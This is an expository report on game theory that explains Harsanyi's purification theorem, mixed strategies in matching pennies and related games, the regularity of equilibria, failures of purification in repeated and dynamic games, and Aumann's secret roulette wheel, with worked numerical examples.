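# Harsanyi purification and private information as a substitute for explicit randomization

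## Why predictable players lose, and what it means to randomize

In game theory, purification replaces a mixed strategy, which leaves a player's choice to chance, with a pure strategy that depends on something only the player knows. Opponents face the same probabilities either way. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1973 that small private differences in preferences produce this effect in almost every finite game. His result is relevant to any player that needs to be unpredictable but does not act at random, such as a computer program that always returns the same output for the same input.

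### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the standard example of a game in which predictable players lose. Two players each put down a coin at the same moment, showing Head or Tail. Player 1 wins one unit from player 2 if the faces match, and otherwise player 2 wins one unit from player 1. In the table, player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column, and each cell gives player 1's payoff followed by player 2's.

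| | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| **Head** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Tail** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

If player 2 knows that player 1 is about to show Head, player 2 shows Tail and collects the unit. Over many rounds, player 1 might follow a more complicated rule, such as alternating the faces, switching after every loss, or showing Head whenever the next digit of π is even. A complicated rule is harder to guess than a simple one, but an opponent who knows it can still work out the next face and win every round. All of these rules are pure strategies, which fix one action for each situation and involve no chance.

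A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. In a single round of matching pennies there are only two pure strategies, Head and Tail, so one number describes a mixed strategy completely. Let player 1 show Head with probability p and player 2 show Head with probability q, independently of each other. The faces match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and subtracting the probability that they differ gives player 1's expected payoff:

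(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If player 1 tosses a fair coin, p is 1/2, the first factor is zero, and the expected payoff is zero for every q. Player 1 therefore wins half the rounds on average, even if player 2 knows that player 1 is tossing a fair coin. But if player 2 sees how the coin landed before choosing a face, player 2 knows player 1's action and wins every time.

A biased coin gives weaker protection. Against an opponent who knows p and exploits it fully, player 1 expects −|2p − 1| per round, which means losing 0.2 units a round on average with a coin that lands Head 60 per cent of the time, and a full unit with a two-headed coin. Only p = 1/2 guarantees an expected payoff of zero, and no strategy guarantees more, since player 2 can also toss a fair coin. However, a fair coin doesn't take advantage of a weak opponent. Against someone who always shows Head, player 1 would earn a unit a round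 by always showing Head, but earns nothing on average by tossing a fair coin.

The economist Thomas Schelling thought this protection was the whole point of randomizing in games of pure conflict. In *Randomization of threats and promises*, Schelling (1959) distinguished two ways an adversary might predict a player's move. The adversary might reason through the problem as the player would, or might notice patterns in the player's past behaviour. Flipping a fair coin prevents both, because the result can't be deduced and follows no pattern.

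### Equilibrium and indifference

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the rest. Matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because in each of the four cells of the table the losing player would do better by showing the other face. It has exactly one in mixed strategies, in which both players show each face with probability 1/2. If player 2 shows Head more than half the time, player 1's only best response is to always show Head, but then player 2 would do best by always showing Tail. The same reasoning applies with the faces swapped if player 2 shows Head less than half the time. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium when players can mix.

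In a mixed equilibrium, every action that a player uses with positive probability has the same expected payoff. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, derives this from the fact that the expected payoff from a mixed strategy is an average of the expected payoffs from its actions, weighted by their probabilities. If one action in the mix had a lower expected payoff than another, the player could raise the average by shifting probability from the first to the second. Because the payoffs are equal, the player is indifferent between the actions, and also between the prescribed mix and any other mix of them.

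If a player's own payoffs leave it indifferent, they cannot be what fixes its probabilities. The opponent's payoffs do that. Take any game with two players and two actions each, and write b₁₁, b₁₂, b₂₁ and b₂₂ for player 2's payoffs, with the row first and the column second. Player 2 mixes only if both columns pay it the same, which requires

p·b₁₁ + (1 − p)·b₂₁ = p·b₁₂ + (1 − p)·b₂₂.

Solving for the probability p with which player 1 plays the top row gives

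p = (b₂₂ − b₂₁) / (b₁₁ − b₁₂ − b₂₁ + b₂₂).

Player 1's payoffs do not appear in the formula. If matching pennies is changed only so that player 1 wins three units instead of one when both coins show Head, player 1 still shows Head half the time in equilibrium, not more often as one would expect, because player 2's payoffs have not changed. Player 2's probability of showing Head, q, falls to 1/3, the value at which 3q − (1 − q) equals (1 − q) − q and player 1 is indifferent again. Osborne warns against reading a motive into this, since no player in the theory chooses probabilities in order to keep the opponent indifferent. These are the only probabilities at which neither player has a reason to change.

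### Two complaints about mixed strategies

Game theorists have long been uneasy about explicit randomization, for two reasons. One is that people do not seem to behave this way. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, found it hard to accept that serious people would base important decisions on the flip of a coin. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, list some exceptions: poker players bluff at random, governments audit taxpayers at random, and some shops offer discounts at random. But they doubt that equilibrium theory explains why. A tax authority wants taxpayers to know its audit rate and cares what that rate is, so it is not indifferent in the way a mixed equilibrium requires. They suggest that children playing matching pennies with their fingers are mostly guessing the other child's choice or trying to mislead.

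The other complaint is that an indifferent player has no incentive to choose the required probabilities over any others. Greinecker and Podczeck (2013) note in *Purification and Independence* that a player who maximizes expected utility never gains by randomizing, because any optimal mixture consists of actions that are already optimal on their own. As Aumann observed, the player's randomizing serves only to keep the others from deviating. If player 2 is tossing a fair coin, player 1 does equally well by showing Head every time, but if player 1 does so and player 2 finds out, the equilibrium no longer holds.

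This second complaint is a stronger objection to mixed equilibrium as a prediction than to randomizing as a precaution. Player 1 is indifferent only while the opponent's behaviour stays fixed. Suppose that, with some small probability λ, player 2 learns player 1's bias and exploits it, and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Player 1's expected payoff is then −λ|2p − 1|. For any λ above zero, the unique best choice is p = 1/2, so a player who sees any chance of being found out has a positive reason to toss a fair coin. In *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, Reny and Robson built a general model on this idea, in which each player privately holds some probability that the opponent will discover its mixed strategy. They showed that, in almost all two-player games, any regular equilibrium (one that moves only slightly when the payoffs change slightly) is close to an equilibrium of their model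 in which nearly every player is strictly optimizing.

### Private information and types

The alternative to flipping a coin starts from the fact that players seldom know everything about one another. In a game of incomplete information, some players are uncertain about basic features of the game. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, I–III*, Harsanyi included among these features the payoffs, the strategies available to each player, and what the other players know. He modeled this uncertainty by giving each player a type, which is everything the player knows privately that can affect its choice, such as its preferences or instructions. Chance assigns the types before play begins, and each player learns its own type but knows only the probabilities of the others' types. A pure strategy is then a rule that assigns one action to each type the player might have.

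In an example from the lecture slides *Bayesian games*, two people each choose between two concerts, B and S. Player 1 prefers B and would like to meet player 2. Player 2 prefers S and is either type m, who wants to meet player 1, or type v, who wants to avoid her. Player 2 knows which type applies, but player 1 thinks the two are equally likely. The cells again give player 1's payoff first.

| | Type m goes to B | Type m goes to S | Type v goes to B | Type v goes to S |
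|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 goes to B** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **Player 1 goes to S** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In one equilibrium, player 1 and type m go to B, and type v goes to S. Type m earns 1 by going to B and would earn 0 by going to S. Type v earns 2 by going to S and would earn 0 by going to B. Player 1 expects 1 from going to B (a payoff of 2 with probability 1/2) and would expect only 1/2 from going to S. Player 1 and both types of player 2 strictly prefer their choices. Yet from player 1's perspective, player 2 goes to each concert with probability 1/2, as if player 2 had tossed a coin.

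### Three readings of a mixed strategy

In the oldest interpretation of a mixed strategy, the probabilities describe a deliberate draw. The player picks the probabilities, operates a random device and follows the result, which this report calls explicit randomization. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and Correlation in Randomized Strategies*, noted that theorists usually had in mind a coin or a roulette wheel, a device on whose probabilities everyone agrees. Both complaints apply to this interpretation, but it requires only that the outcome of the draw stay hidden until the opponent has moved. The opponent may know the device, the probabilities and the player's whole way of thinking.

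Harsanyi answered in 1973 by supposing that each player's payoffs undergo small, independent random disturbances that only that player can see. Given its own disturbance and its estimate of what the others will do, each player has a single best action and takes it. The result is an equilibrium in pure strategies whose observed frequencies approach those of the original mixed equilibrium as the disturbances shrink. In Aumann's summary, "nobody really randomizes". This meets both complaints, because the players toss no coins and are no longer indifferent.

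Purification requires that suitable private reasons exist. Osborne and Rubinstein raise this objection to a related account, in which the private information has no effect on payoffs. If a manager's decisions depend on what he had for breakfast, then a change in his diet or in the price of eggs changes how often he takes each action, and the equilibrium no longer holds. They argue that anyone who relies on such an account should name the hidden variables and show that they vary enough to produce the required probabilities. They add that economists who use mixed strategies rarely do so. The demand is just as reasonable when the private information does affect payoffs.

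On the remaining reading, the probabilities describe the opponent's uncertainty. This reading grew out of Aumann's 1974 paper, which placed the game inside a space of possible states of the world, about which each player has private information and personal probabilities (Forges and Ray, 2024, *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*). Aumann stated it explicitly in 1987. In matching pennies, each player knows which face he will show, and the one-half is the probability that the other player assigns to it. This requires no disturbance to the payoffs, but the theory then predicts little about what players do. As Osborne and Rubinstein point out, it implies only that each player takes some action that is a best response to the equilibrium beliefs, and in matching pennies both actions qualify. It also does not explain how the opponent became uncertain or what would keep him uncertain.

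Osborne describes a population version of matching pennies that shows the difference between these readings. Half the people who might be player 1 always show Head, and half always show Tail. Player 2 faces even odds against a stranger from this population, although nobody in it ever randomizes. If player 2 recognizes the opponent and knows which side they always show, player 2 wins every time, whereas recognizing an opponent who flips a coin would not help.

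An agent that always acts the same way on the same inputs is like a member of that population. It cannot randomize deliberately unless someone gives it a random number, and describing its opponent as uncertain does not make the opponent uncertain. It might still be unpredictable if its choice depended on a private input, such as a preference or an instruction from the person or organisation it acts for (its principal). If the opponent, given everything it knows, thinks Head and Tail equally likely, it can expect to win no more than it would against a fair coin. But Harsanyi was explaining how equilibrium frequencies could arise without anyone choosing them, and his model assumes that players don't know one another's payoffs. This leaves open whether hidden reasons protect an agent as well as a coin would when the opponent tries to discover them.

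## How small private preferences make deterministic play look random

### A matcher and an evader

A lopsided version of matching pennies illustrates Harsanyi's construction. The matcher gets 3 if both players show heads, 1 if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. The evader gets 1 if the faces differ and nothing if they match.

| | Evader shows Head | Evader shows Tail |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher shows Head** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
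| **Matcher shows Tail** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let the matcher show Head with probability p and the evader with probability q. The matcher expects 3q from Head and 1 − q from Tail, so it is indifferent when q = 1/4. The evader expects 1 − p from Head and p from Tail, so it is indifferent when p = 1/2. These probabilities form the game's only equilibrium, in which the matcher's expected payoff is 3/4 and the evader's is 1/2.

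Now suppose that each player has a slight private taste for or against showing Head. The matcher receives an extra εs whenever it shows Head, and the evader an extra εt, whatever the other player does. Both players know ε, which sets the size of these payoff shocks. The numbers s and t are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and each player sees only its own.

The matcher does best to show Head whenever 3q + εs is greater than 1 − q, and the evader whenever 1 − p + εt is greater than p. Each player therefore has a cut-off, and shows Head if its draw is above it:

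matcher: s > (1 − 4q)/ε

evader: t > (2p − 1)/ε.

A uniform draw between −1 and 1 exceeds a cut-off c with probability (1 − c)/2. Putting the two cut-offs into this formula gives p and q in terms of each other, and the results rearrange to

4q − 1 = ε(2p − 1)

2p − 1 = ε(1 − 2q).

With ε = 0, these are just the conditions for indifference in the original game. For any ε above zero the solution is

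q = (ε² + 1) / (2(ε² + 2))

p = 1/2 + ε / (2(ε² + 2)).

This is the only equilibrium. The matcher shows Head more often as q rises, while the evader shows it less often as p rises, so both relationships can hold at only one pair of values for p and q. The table gives the solution for several shock sizes.

| ε | Matcher's cut-off for s | Evader's cut-off for t | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
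| 0.5 | −0.222 | 0.444 | 0.611 | 0.278 |
| 0.1 | −0.050 | 0.498 | 0.525 | 0.251 |
| 0.01 | −0.005 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.250 |

No player randomizes in this game. When ε is 0.1, an evader with t = 0.6 always shows Head and one with t = 0.4 always shows Tail. But a matcher who doesn't know t faces Head with probability 0.251, almost the same as in the mixed equilibrium.

### Why a symmetric taste produces Head a quarter of the time

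In equilibrium, the evader can't simply show Head when it enjoys doing so and Tail when it doesn't. It is as likely to enjoy showing Head as to dislike it, so it would show Head half the time. The matcher would then expect 3/2 from Head and 1/2 from Tail, and would show Head every time. Every evader who had been showing Head would therefore gain nearly a full unit by switching to Tail.

In equilibrium the matcher shows Head slightly more than half the time. When ε is 0.1, it shows Head 52.5 per cent of the time, so the evader expects about 0.475 from Head and 0.525 from Tail before adding its shock. An evader shows Head only if its shock favours Head by more than the difference, 0.05. Since the shock εt ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, about a quarter of evaders show Head. If the shocks are ten times smaller, the matcher's bias is also about ten times smaller, and the share of evaders who show Head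 stays close to a quarter.

The shape of the distribution hardly matters either. Suppose t is uniform between 0 and 1, so that every evader likes Head at least a little. The same steps give q = (ε² + 1)/(ε² + 4), or 0.252 when ε is 0.1. The matcher now shows Head 53.7 per cent of the time, which raises the evader's cut-off to 0.748. For any distribution without gaps or lumps, the cut-off settles near the value that a quarter of the draws exceed.

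### What the evader's secret is worth

A matcher who knows the evader's rule, but not t, can calculate that q is 0.251. Ignoring its own small shock, it then expects a payoff of 0.754 from always showing Head and 0.749 from always showing Tail. Knowing the rule therefore gains the matcher almost nothing, since it already expected about 0.75 in the mixed equilibrium.

A matcher who also knows t can predict exactly which face the evader will show and copy it. The matcher then gets 3 when the evader shows Head and 1 when the evader shows Tail, which averages 1 + 2q, or about 1.50, double its payoff without knowing t. The evader used to avoid a match about half the time, but now it never does, and its only remaining payoff comes from its shock.

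The matcher would also average 1.50 against a weighted coin if it saw how the coin landed. An evader using a coin must hide only the result of the toss, while one relying on a private preference must hide the preference and anything that would let the matcher infer it.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem extends the example to games with any finite number of players and actions. *A short proof of Harsanyi's purification theorem* (Govindan, Reny and Robson, 2003) proves it under weaker technical conditions than Harsanyi's original. In the original game, player i's payoff is gᵢ(a) when the players choose the combination of actions a. In the perturbed game, it is gᵢ(a) + ηᵢ(a), where ηᵢ(a) is a payoff shock that only player i sees. Each combination has a separate shock, so a player's private taste may depend on the other players' actions as well as the player's own.

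Different players' shocks must be independent, and whatever the other players do, a player's shocks must have zero probability of leaving it exactly indifferent between two of its actions. The second condition holds whenever a player's shocks across all combinations of actions have a joint probability density. It also holds in more restricted cases such as the matcher–evader example, where a single number determines all of a player's shocks.

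Let α be a regular equilibrium of the original game, and take any sequence of shock distributions that concentrate more and more closely on zero. For every tolerance κ > 0, all the perturbed games far enough along the sequence have a pure-strategy equilibrium that satisfies

|ν(a) − α₁(a₁) × α₂(a₂) × … × α_I(a_I)| ≤ κ for every combination a.

Here I is the number of players, ν(a) is the probability that the players choose a in the perturbed game, and the product is the probability of a in the original equilibrium. An observer who sees the actions but not the private shocks can hardly tell the two distributions apart.

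Whether an equilibrium is regular, and so moves only slightly when the payoffs do, depends on the equations that it satisfies. Doraszelski and Escobar (2009), in *A Theory of Regular Markov Perfect Equilibria in Dynamic Stochastic Games*, write one equation for each action, in which the action's probability multiplies its advantage over a reference action that the player also uses. With Tail as the reference action, the matcher–evader equations reduce to

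p(4q − 1) = 0

q(1 − 2p) = 0.

The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which the left-hand sides change as p and q change. At p = 1/2 and q = 1/4, its rows are (0, 2) and (−1/2, 0). The determinant is 0 × 0 − 2 × (−1/2) = 1, which isn't zero, so the equilibrium is regular.

Most games have only regular equilibria. Harsanyi, in *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points*, proved that almost all finite games have a finite and odd number of equilibria, and Doraszelski and Escobar credit the same paper with proving that these equilibria are generally regular. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a payoff table filled with random real numbers has zero probability of being one. For two-player games, *Regularity and Stability of Equilibrium Points of Bimatrix Games* adds that the games with only regular equilibria form an open and dense set. This means that a small enough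 change to such a game's payoffs keeps it in the set, and an arbitrarily small change to any other game's payoffs can bring it in.

Because the theorem applies to each regular equilibrium separately, the shocks don't select one equilibrium over another. Suppose that two players each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses B with probability 2/3. Give each player a private extra payoff for A of εη, with η uniform between −1 and 1. A player who expects the other to choose B with probability π then chooses A whenever η > (3π − 2)/ε. If both players follow this rule, they choose B with probability

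π = (2 − ε) / (3 − 2ε),

which is 0.679 when ε is 0.1 and approaches 2/3 as ε shrinks. The other two equilibria survive unchanged, because a shock of at most 0.1 can't persuade anyone to miscoordinate and lose 1 or 2 units.

### Why the theorem holds

Under the theorem, perturbed games have equilibria in pure strategies, and some of these lie close to any given regular equilibrium of the original game. Only the second claim requires the original game's equilibrium to be regular.

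Existence depends on ties being rare. When the other players' action probabilities are fixed, two of a player's actions tie only if the difference between their shocks exactly cancels the difference between their expected payoffs, which has probability zero. There are finitely many pairs of actions, so almost every type has one strictly best action. In the matcher–evader game with ε = 0.1, only an evader whose t exactly equals the cut-off is indifferent, and that evader's choice does not affect q.

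The remaining step is to find probabilities that are consistent with one another. Let σ be a list of probabilities for all players' actions. If everyone expects σ, each player's best action depends on its shock. Let g(σ) be the list of how often each action is best. Small changes in σ produce small changes in g(σ), so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that g(σ) = σ for at least one σ. That σ is an equilibrium because players choose each action as often as everyone expects. The argument works for shocks of any size.

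For the approximation, let f(σ) = 0 be the equilibrium equations of the original game and h(σ) = 0 those of the perturbed game, which are equivalent to g(σ) = σ. Some small region around the regular equilibrium α contains no other solution of f(σ) = 0. The blended system (1 − w)f + w·h = 0 changes from the first system to the second as w goes from 0 to 1. Govindan and colleagues use a topological result that guarantees h(σ) = 0 a solution inside the region if the Jacobian of f at α has a non-zero determinant and no blended system has a solution on the region's boundary. Regularity ensures that the determinant is non-zero. In one dimension, this means the graph of f crosses the horizontal axis at an angle, so it still crosses after a slight bend, whereas a graph that only touched the axis might no longer meet it.

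The remaining step is to show that, for small shocks, no blended system has a solution on the boundary. Doraszelski and Escobar, who adapt the proof to dynamic games, begin with actions that are worse than the best one by a fixed amount ψ. Such an action becomes best only if the shocks differ by at least ψ. This happens with probability at most 2/ψ times the expected size of the player's largest shock, which falls to zero as the shocks shrink. If boundary solutions existed for arbitrarily small shocks, they would accumulate at a point on the boundary where nobody used an inferior action. That point would be an equilibrium of the original game, which is impossible because the region was chosen so that its only equilibrium is α, and α is not on the boundary.

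These arguments address the complaint that a player has no reason to keep to its mix, but the reasons they supply are weak. When ε is 0.1, an evader with t = 0.6 strictly prefers Head but gains only 0.01 by showing it rather than Tail. Averaged over all values of t, choosing the wrong face would reduce the evader's payoff by about 0.06. As the shocks shrink, the players' behaviour approaches the mixed equilibrium, and their losses from departing from it approach zero.

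### What the theorem assumes

The shocks must be independent across players, so that players can't infer anyone else's taste from their own. If the matcher's s were correlated with the evader's t, the matcher could use s to improve its guess, and the calculation above would no longer hold. The shocks must also be diffuse. If every evader had the same value of t, all of them would show Head or all would show Tail, unless they were indifferent and randomized. No cut-off could then produce a frequency of a quarter.

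The players must also know the distribution of the shocks. Suppose both players believe t is uniform between −1 and 1, but this evader's t always falls between 0 and 1. The evader applies the cut-off of 0.498 and shows Head about half the time. A matcher who discovers this can earn about 1.51 by always showing Head, roughly twice its equilibrium payoff. If both players knew the true distribution, the cut-off would rise to 0.748 and the evader would again show Head about a quarter of the time.

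Osborne and Rubinstein's manager, whose decisions change with the price of eggs, faces a similar problem. In Harsanyi's model, a change in the distribution of private reasons needn't disrupt the equilibrium, but only because everyone knows about the change and adjusts to it.

Players must also estimate each other's frequencies accurately, and their estimates must be more accurate when the shocks are smaller. The evader's cut-off is (2p − 1)/ε. When ε is 0.1, an evader who believes that p is 0.5 instead of 0.525 sets its cut-off at zero and shows Head half the time, twice as often as it should. When ε is 0.01, underestimating p by 0.0025 has the same effect. A player with a weighted coin can set it to land Head a quarter of the time without estimating the opponent's frequencies so precisely. Harsanyi's theorem shows that suitable cut-offs exist, but it doesn't explain how the players find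 them.

The model also draws new tastes each time the game is played. If an evader's taste stays the same between rounds, the matcher can learn it from past play.

### Weakly dominated strategies

One action weakly dominates another if it never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one. Even slight uncertainty about payoffs can eliminate equilibria that rely on weakly dominated actions. Suppose two players each choose Accept or Refuse, and each gets 1 if both accept and 0 otherwise. Both refusing is a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by accepting alone, even though Accept weakly dominates Refuse.

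If each player also receives a private payoff shock for accepting, drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, at least half of all types accept whatever they expect the other player to do, because their shock is positive and accepting never lowers their original payoff. Each player therefore expects the other to accept with probability at least 1/2. Accepting is then worth at least 1/2 before the shock, which can subtract at most 0.1, so every type accepts. The perturbed game has no equilibrium near mutual refusal, however small the shocks are.

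Mutual refusal would survive if the shocks always slightly favored refusing. But the theorem guarantees a nearby equilibrium for every sequence of vanishing shocks, and this fails here because mutual refusal isn't a regular equilibrium. If x and y are the probabilities of accepting, both equilibrium equations are xy = 0, so every entry of the Jacobian is zero at x = y = 0. Doraszelski and Escobar show that a regular equilibrium gives positive probability to every best reply, but when both players refuse, accepting is also a best reply and has probability zero.

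### Dynamic games

Exact ties are rare in payoff tables filled in at random, but games played in stages routinely produce them. If an early move ends the game, the payoff is the same whatever the players planned to do later, so a table of complete strategies repeats that payoff in several cells. The claim that almost all games have only regular equilibria applies to tables without these built-in repetitions. A player may also face the same decision after different histories, and an equilibrium may require the player to treat those histories differently even though nothing the player cares about has changed.

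*Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* (Bhaskar, 1998) gives an example of this. Each person lives for two periods, with two units of a good when young and none when old. The units can't be divided or stored, but a young person can give one to the person who is then old. Suppose a lifetime is worth 3 with one unit consumed in each period, 2 with two units consumed when young and none when old, and 4 with two consumed when young and one when old. Everyone would rather give one unit and receive one later than neither give nor receive.

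If the young can see the whole past, a simple rule sustains the transfers: give unless some earlier young person failed to give. Now suppose each young person sees only whether the previous one gave. Someone who sees that the previous person kept both units should punish by doing the same. But the next generation can't tell punishment from selfishness and will punish in turn. That person therefore does better to give, so the threat of punishment isn't credible, and no equilibrium in pure strategies sustains transfers.

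A mixed strategy solves this problem. Each young person gives if the previous one gave, and otherwise gives with probability 1/2. Someone who gives will receive a unit when old, for a lifetime payoff of 3. Someone who keeps both units will receive a unit with probability 1/2, for an expected payoff of (4 + 2)/2 = 3. Every young person is therefore indifferent between giving and keeping, so following the rule is an equilibrium. In this equilibrium everyone gives, and people randomize only if someone deviates.

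A private taste for giving can't replace the randomization here, although Harsanyi's theorem suggests that after a deviation the more generous half would give and the rest would not. A young person's prospects depend only on how the next generation will respond to his choice, and that generation can't see what the person before him did. So for almost every taste he has one best action, and it is the same whether or not the previous person gave. But if nobody responds to the previous person's choice, giving earns no reward. With these numbers, giving lowers the giver's payoff by 1, far more than a small taste for giving can offset, so the transfers stop. Bhaskar concludes that zero transfers is the only outcome consistent with everyone being rational and knowing that everyone else is.

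Bhaskar later described a simple finite game, played in stages, whose mixed equilibria also cannot be purified, even with typical payoffs at its end points.

The repeated prisoners' dilemma raises a similar difficulty. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator −1. Defecting therefore always gains a player 1 in the current round. Suppose each player cooperates with probability 0.9 if the other cooperated in the previous round, and with probability 0.275 if the other defected. Cooperating now raises the other's probability of cooperating next round by 0.625. The other's cooperation is worth 2, so if payoffs lose a fifth of their value each round, cooperating now gains a player 0.8 × 0.625 × 2 = 1. This equals what the player gives up by not defecting, so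 both players are always indifferent and the strategies form an equilibrium.

In *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008) gave each player a fresh, independent payoff shock in every round. They studied equilibria in which players randomize and remember only the last round. For almost all distributions of the shocks, no equilibrium of the perturbed game with the same one-round memory comes close to these. If players can condition on the entire history, however, every equilibrium that gives positive probability to every action after every history can be approximated. An earlier version by Bhaskar and colleagues (2004) stated the negative result for any finite memory, except for equilibria in which the two players' probabilities always match.

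Doraszelski and Escobar regard these failures as knife-edge cases. They study stochastic games, in which the players' actions affect both their current payoffs and the state of the world in the next period. They focus on Markov perfect equilibria, in which strategies depend only on the current state and are optimal from every state onwards. Once the value of future play is fixed, the choice in each state resembles a one-shot game, so they can apply Harsanyi's method to all the states together. They prove that in almost all stochastic games with finitely many states and actions, every Markov perfect equilibrium is regular, and that fresh private shocks in each period purify all of these equilibria.

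In one example, two firms share a market that is profitable only if one of them leaves. Suppose a monopolist earns 1 a year, competing firms earn nothing, a departing firm gets 5 for its assets, and a year's delay reduces the value of money by a tenth. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each firm leaves with probability 1/9 each year. This equilibrium is regular, so it has a purified version in which each firm privately learns of a small change in its prospects every year and leaves when the change favours leaving strongly enough.

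Some mixed equilibria of the repeated prisoners' dilemma are regular too. With the payoffs above, the players might cooperate with probability 0.79 in each round until somebody defects, and then defect forever. Doraszelski and Escobar find that this equilibrium is regular. Its players mix only until somebody defects, after which each strictly prefers to defect. A regular equilibrium has no others arbitrarily close to it, so the equilibrium with probabilities 0.9 and 0.275 can't be regular. Any other pair that differs by 0.625, such as 0.8 and 0.175, would work equally well.

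Doraszelski and Escobar's defence is mathematically sound, but it is of little use to players who really are in a repeated game. Repeated games are a negligible fraction of stochastic games because their payoffs don't depend on what happened in the previous round. Many real situations have this property, at least approximately, and players in them may want to punish or reward past behaviour that no longer affects anyone's payoffs.

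Private shocks can also change what players infer from an unexpected move. In the draft *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024) add an independent shock to each player's payoff at every possible end of a game. They call a set of strategies purifiable if it is the limit of equilibria for some sequence of vanishing shocks, and strongly purifiable if this is true of every such sequence. They begin with games in which players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. Backward induction solves these games by finding the best final move, then the best move before it, and so on back to the start. For typical payoffs, this gives a single prediction. If no player moves more than once on any path through the game, the backward-induction strategies are strongly purifiable and no others are purifiable.

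The result changes when a player can move more than once. In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue. Continuing increases the total payoff, but a player who continues loses out if the other stops at the next turn. Under backward induction, the first player stops immediately. If he continues instead and the payoffs are certain, the second player might dismiss this as a slip and still expect him to stop at his next turn. With private shocks, a more likely explanation is that he has an unusually strong reason to reach one of the later endings, which may lead him to continue again. The second player therefore can't be confident that the first player will stop, even if all the shocks are tiny and independent.

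In the centipede game, the backward-induction strategies are purifiable but not strongly purifiable, and some purifiable equilibria include plans that backward induction would reject. Every purifiable equilibrium still produces the backward-induction outcome, in which the first player stops at once. If each player's payoff shocks also have the same distribution at every ending, only the backward-induction strategies remain purifiable.

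Bhaskar and Stinchcombe apply this last condition, which they call symmetric purification, to a standard signalling game. A newcomer who is either strong or weak chooses beer or quiche for breakfast, and an onlooker then decides whether to fight him. Strong newcomers prefer beer and weak ones prefer quiche, but both care more about avoiding a fight. In one equilibrium both types drink beer, and in another both eat quiche because the onlooker would assume that anyone who drank beer was weak. Symmetric purification allows the beer equilibrium but rules out the quiche one.

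## Using a secret that affects no payoff as a coin

Harsanyi's players act on private tastes that change their payoffs. A player can also act on private information that affects no payoff, such as a number that nobody else has seen. If the number is varied enough and opponents know nothing about it, the player can use it to reproduce any mixed strategy without tossing a coin.

### The secret roulette wheel

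In the mixed equilibrium of the matcher–evader game, the evader shows Head with probability 1/4. Suppose the evader privately observes a signal w before each round, which is uniform between 0 and 1 and affects nobody's payoff. The evader shows Head if w is below 1/4 and Tail otherwise. This is a pure strategy, because w determines which face the evader shows. But the matcher can't see w, so from the matcher's perspective the evader still shows Head with probability 1/4, and either choice gives the matcher an expected payoff of 3/4, as in the mixed equilibrium.

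The same method works for any number of actions. A player who should take three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of those lengths, then takes the action whose piece contains w. If the probabilities should depend on something else the player knows, the player cuts the interval differently in each case.

Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 and called the device a secret roulette wheel. He called an event secret for a player who can observe it if it is independent of everything the other players know, even when they pool their information. He called an event objective if all players assign it the same probability. Aumann proved that players who act only on events that are both secret and objective can reach exactly the payoffs of the game's Nash equilibria, if each player has a rich enough supply of such events.

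The wheel's advantage over Harsanyi's payoff shocks is that the cut-off is 1/4 however often the matcher shows Head, and the evader's frequency is exactly 1/4 rather than close to it.

But the evader now has no reason to follow the rule, because it is indifferent between the faces, as in the mixed equilibrium. The wheel therefore addresses the objection that people don't toss coins, but not the objection that an indifferent player has no incentive to choose the required probabilities.

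Greinecker and Podczeck go further and see no conceptual reason to distinguish a mixed strategy from a deterministic rule that uses a secret chance device. They say pure strategies built this way "are not pure enough". On this view, the evader is still randomizing, but the random draw happens when w is determined rather than at the moment of choice.

### How varied the signal must be

A signal with finitely many values can reproduce only some probabilities. Suppose the evader's signal takes eight equally likely values, like the result of three coin tosses that only the evader has seen. Any rule assigns Head to some number k of these values, so the evader shows Head with probability k/8. The evader can therefore show Head with probability 1/4 or 1/2, but not 1/3, which lies between 2/8 and 3/8.

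The effect of this error is easiest to see in a zero-sum game. Suppose the evader pays the matcher 2 if both show Head, 1 if both show Tail, and nothing otherwise. The evader does best to show Head with probability 1/3, and then pays 2/3 a round on average whatever the matcher does. If it shows Head with probability 2/8, a matcher who knows this always shows Tail and collects 3/4 a round on average. If it shows Head with probability 3/8, the matcher always shows Head and again averages 3/4. Either way, the evader pays an average of 1/12 more a round because its signal is coarse.

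With 64 equally likely values, the evader can assign Head to 21 of them, and the extra loss falls to 1/192. No fixed number of fair coin tosses gives a probability of exactly 1/3, because no power of two is divisible by three.

The signal's values needn't be equally likely. If the most likely value has probability m, the player can get within m/2 of any target probability by adding values to the Head group one at a time and stopping just before or after the group's total probability passes the target, whichever is closer. The guaranteed precision therefore depends on the probability of the most likely value, not the number of values. In matching pennies, a player whose signal takes one value 90 per cent of the time must show one face at least that often, and loses an average of at least 0.8 units a round to an opponent who knows the rule.

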